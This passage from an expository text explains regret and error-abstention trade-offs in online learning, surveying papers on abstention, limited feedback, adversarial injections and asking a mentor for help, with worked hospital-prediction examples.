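Neither bound covers a population that is missing from the data, and such a population can account for most of the total regret. Suppose hospital C is missing from the data but supplies 10% of future cases, and regret on the other 90% is 0.001 per case. If regret at C is 0.06 per case, the lowest worst-case regret found earlier, C adds 0.006 to the average and the other hospitals together add 0.0009. More data from the other hospitals could reduce only the 0.0009.

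### Learning while in use

Those two bounds apply to a rule learned once from a fixed dataset. A system that keeps learning after deployment also accumulates regret on the cases it handles while learning, and how fast that regret grows depends on when the system receives the correct answer.

*Knows What It Knows* (Li, Littman and Walsh, 2008) sets a very strict standard. With high probability, the system must never give an answer that is off by more than a set tolerance. It may say "I don't know" a limited number of times, and it observes the outcome each time it does.

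One of their examples is a bar with a group of regular customers. One customer starts a fight whenever present, unless a second customer, the peacemaker, is also there. The system has to predict whether there will be a fight without knowing who these two are. It keeps a list of all the pairs that fit what happened on earlier evenings. If every pair on the list gives the same prediction, it answers. Otherwise it abstains by saying "I don't know", observes whether there is a fight, and removes at least one pair. With 10 customers there are 90 possible pairs, so it abstains at most 89 times. A system that memorised the outcome for every possible group of customers might need to abstain 1,024 times.

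Allowing a few errors can greatly reduce abstentions. *The Extended Littlestone's Dimension for Learning with Mistakes and Abstentions* (2016) describes an earlier algorithm that makes at most k errors and abstains at most (k + 1) × H^(1/(k + 1)) times, where H is the number of possible rules. For the 90 pairs, allowing one error lowers the limit from 89 abstentions to 18.

The bar involves no randomness, but most medical outcomes do. The method of Li and colleagues needs ln(2/δ)/(2ε²) observations to estimate an unknown probability to within ε, with a chance δ of failure. Estimating B's error rate to within 0.10 with 95% confidence would take 185 labels. Twenty labels did well in the earlier calculation because the system had to learn only whether the error rate was high enough to justify abstaining, and a wrong choice added little regret when the rate was near that threshold.

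*Fast Rates for Online Prediction with Abstention* (Neu and Zhivotovskiy, 2020) considers a system that receives the right answer after every case, even when it abstains. The system combines the predictions of N models and gives less weight to those that have made more errors. It abstains with a probability of twice the total weight of the models in the minority. If models with 80% of the weight predict pneumonia, it abstains 40% of the time and otherwise answers "pneumonia".

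If each abstention counts as a fraction c of an error, and c is below one half, the expected regret with N models is at most ln(N) / (2 × (1 − 2c)), no matter how many cases arrive. With ten models, this bound is about 1.9 errors in total when c is 0.20 and about 58 when c is 0.49. Without the option to abstain, the corresponding bound grows with the square root of the number of cases and reaches about 107 errors after 10,000 cases.

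This regret is again measured against the best model that never abstains. If all ten models are wrong on 30% of B's cases, a system that matched them would meet the bound but lose 0.10 more per case than one that always abstained in B.

### When abstaining hides the outcome

Often nobody finds out whether a withheld answer was right. *Online Learning with Abstentions* (Cortes, DeSalvo and colleagues, 2017) studies this situation, using the example of a voice assistant that asks the user to rephrase a question. The system learns every model's loss when it answers, but when it abstains it learns only the loss of the models that would also have abstained, which is c, the loss assigned to abstaining.

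The method has an expected regret of at most √(2 × (c² + 1) × T × ln K) after T cases with K models, where c is the abstention penalty. With ten models, a penalty of 0.20 and 10,000 cases, this bound is about 219, or 0.022 per case. It is much larger than 1.9, but the standard is also higher because the comparison includes models that can abstain.

A simpler system can keep abstaining when it should answer. Suppose B's true error rate is 0.05, but the system happened to get three of its first 20 cases wrong and now abstains there. If nobody checks the withheld answers, the system gets no new evidence about B, and with 200 cases a month, regret grows by 30 a month indefinitely. A system that wrongly answers B's cases keeps receiving evidence of its errors and corrects itself, so needless abstention lasts longer when outcomes are known only for answered cases.

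The system can avoid this problem by answering a small random share of cases. If it answers 5% of B's cases, it gets ten new labels a month. Even if the true error rate is 0.30, this adds a regret of only 1 a month, compared with the 30 a month it could avoid if the rate is 0.05.

For predictions, staff can avoid even this by comparing withheld answers with what happened to the patients. Lamaakal and colleagues' system can keep requesting labels while it abstains. Its error bound requires a uniformly random sample of recent cases, so staff can't label only the easiest ones to check. They could sample at random within each hospital to get a separate bound for B. A withheld treatment recommendation is harder to check, because the patient may have had a different treatment.

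*Online Selective Classification with Limited Feedback* (Gangrade, Kag and colleagues, 2021) covers the reverse case, where the system learns the right answer only after it abstains. The paper's example is a small device that can pass a case to a more accurate model in the cloud. A system that answers everything never learns which answers were wrong, as with the queue of reviewers described earlier.

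Gangrade and colleagues' method starts with a list of candidate rules and removes any that it observes making an error. When the remaining rules disagree, it abstains at random with probability p. With p = 0.05, a bad rule makes about 20 errors on average before the system observes one, and the random abstentions affect at most about 5% of cases. If p is proportional to 1/√T, where T is the number of cases, errors and excess abstentions both grow roughly as √T. They proved that no method can make one grow more slowly without making the other grow faster.

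| Method | When the system sees the outcome | Compared with | Growth over T cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | After abstaining | The correct answer, within a tolerance | Limited number of abstentions |
| Neu and Zhivotovskiy | Always | Best model that never abstains | Limited regret |
| Cortes and colleagues | After answering | Best model, which may abstain | √T regret |
| Gangrade and colleagues | After abstaining | Best rule that makes no errors, which may abstain | √T errors and √T excess abstentions |

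### Ordinary cases mixed with unfamiliar ones

A deployed system may receive mostly ordinary cases and some very unusual ones, such as patients transferred from an unknown hospital. *Tight Mistake-Abstention Tradeoffs for Sequential Prediction under Adversarial Injections* (Blanchard, Edelman and colleagues, 2026) studies a stream of ordinary cases into which an adversary can insert any number of others. The system is penalized for every wrong answer, but for an abstention only when the case is ordinary. It can count its errors, but it never finds out which abstentions were penalized.

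If the system doesn't know in advance what ordinary cases look like, then over T cases it can keep errors to about T^α and needless abstentions to about d × T^(1 − α), for any α that is at least 0 and less than 1. Here d is the VC dimension, the measure of flexibility used earlier. Leaving out constants, with 10,000 cases and d = 1, the system could aim for 100 errors and 100 needless abstentions, or 10 errors and 1,000 needless abstentions. For some classes of rules, no method can do better on both. This result assumes that the adversary chooses the inserted cases in advance. The trade-off is essentially the same if the system sees no outcome after abstaining.

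Knowing the distribution of ordinary cases helps a great deal. For the same 10,000 cases, Blanchard and colleagues guarantee at most 32 errors and, on average, at most two needless abstentions.

These guarantees require one of the permitted rules to be right on every case, including the inserted ones. Montasser (2026), in *Agnostic Online Learning with Reliable Abstention*, drops that assumption and measures errors against those of the best permitted rule. For a somewhat narrower set of problems, a system can then keep both its excess errors and its needless abstentions to about T^(2/3), or roughly 460 for 10,000 cases, ignoring constants and some smaller factors.

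### Errors that cannot be undone

Average regret is a poor guide if one error can be catastrophic. An agent with a 0.1% chance of causing a disaster on each case looks very safe on average, but its chance of getting through 10,000 cases without one is about 1 in 22,000. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) measures regret by the agent's overall chance of avoiding disaster, compared with that of a mentor it can ask. The agent never observes the risk of an action and learns only by seeing what the mentor would do.

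They proved that, in general, an agent that asks for help less and less often is almost certain to cause a disaster in the worst case, even if the mentor is perfectly safe. If the mentor's decisions instead follow a rule from a class that is simple enough to learn, both the agent's extra risk of disaster and the share of cases on which it asks for help approach zero over time. The proof assumes that an action the mentor considers right in one case is nearly as safe in a similar case.

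*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) extends this to agents that must also earn rewards, in environments where an action can permanently change what is possible later. The paper defines regret by comparing the agent's whole history with the mentor's from the same starting point. Some earlier definitions judged each decision only by what was still possible, so an agent that had crashed a car could count as successful if it did as well as possible afterwards.

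Again, the agent's average regret and its rate of asking for help approach zero, but progress can be very slow. If n numbers describe each situation, the bound on average regret after T steps shrinks in proportion to T^(−1/(2n + 2)). With n = 10, halving the bound takes about 4 million times as many steps.

The assumption about similar cases matters most in a new setting. An agent that asks for help only in unfamiliar situations would not ask at hospital C, where the records look just like those from A and B. If patients there need different treatment, the agent could repeat a harmful decision without consulting the mentor.
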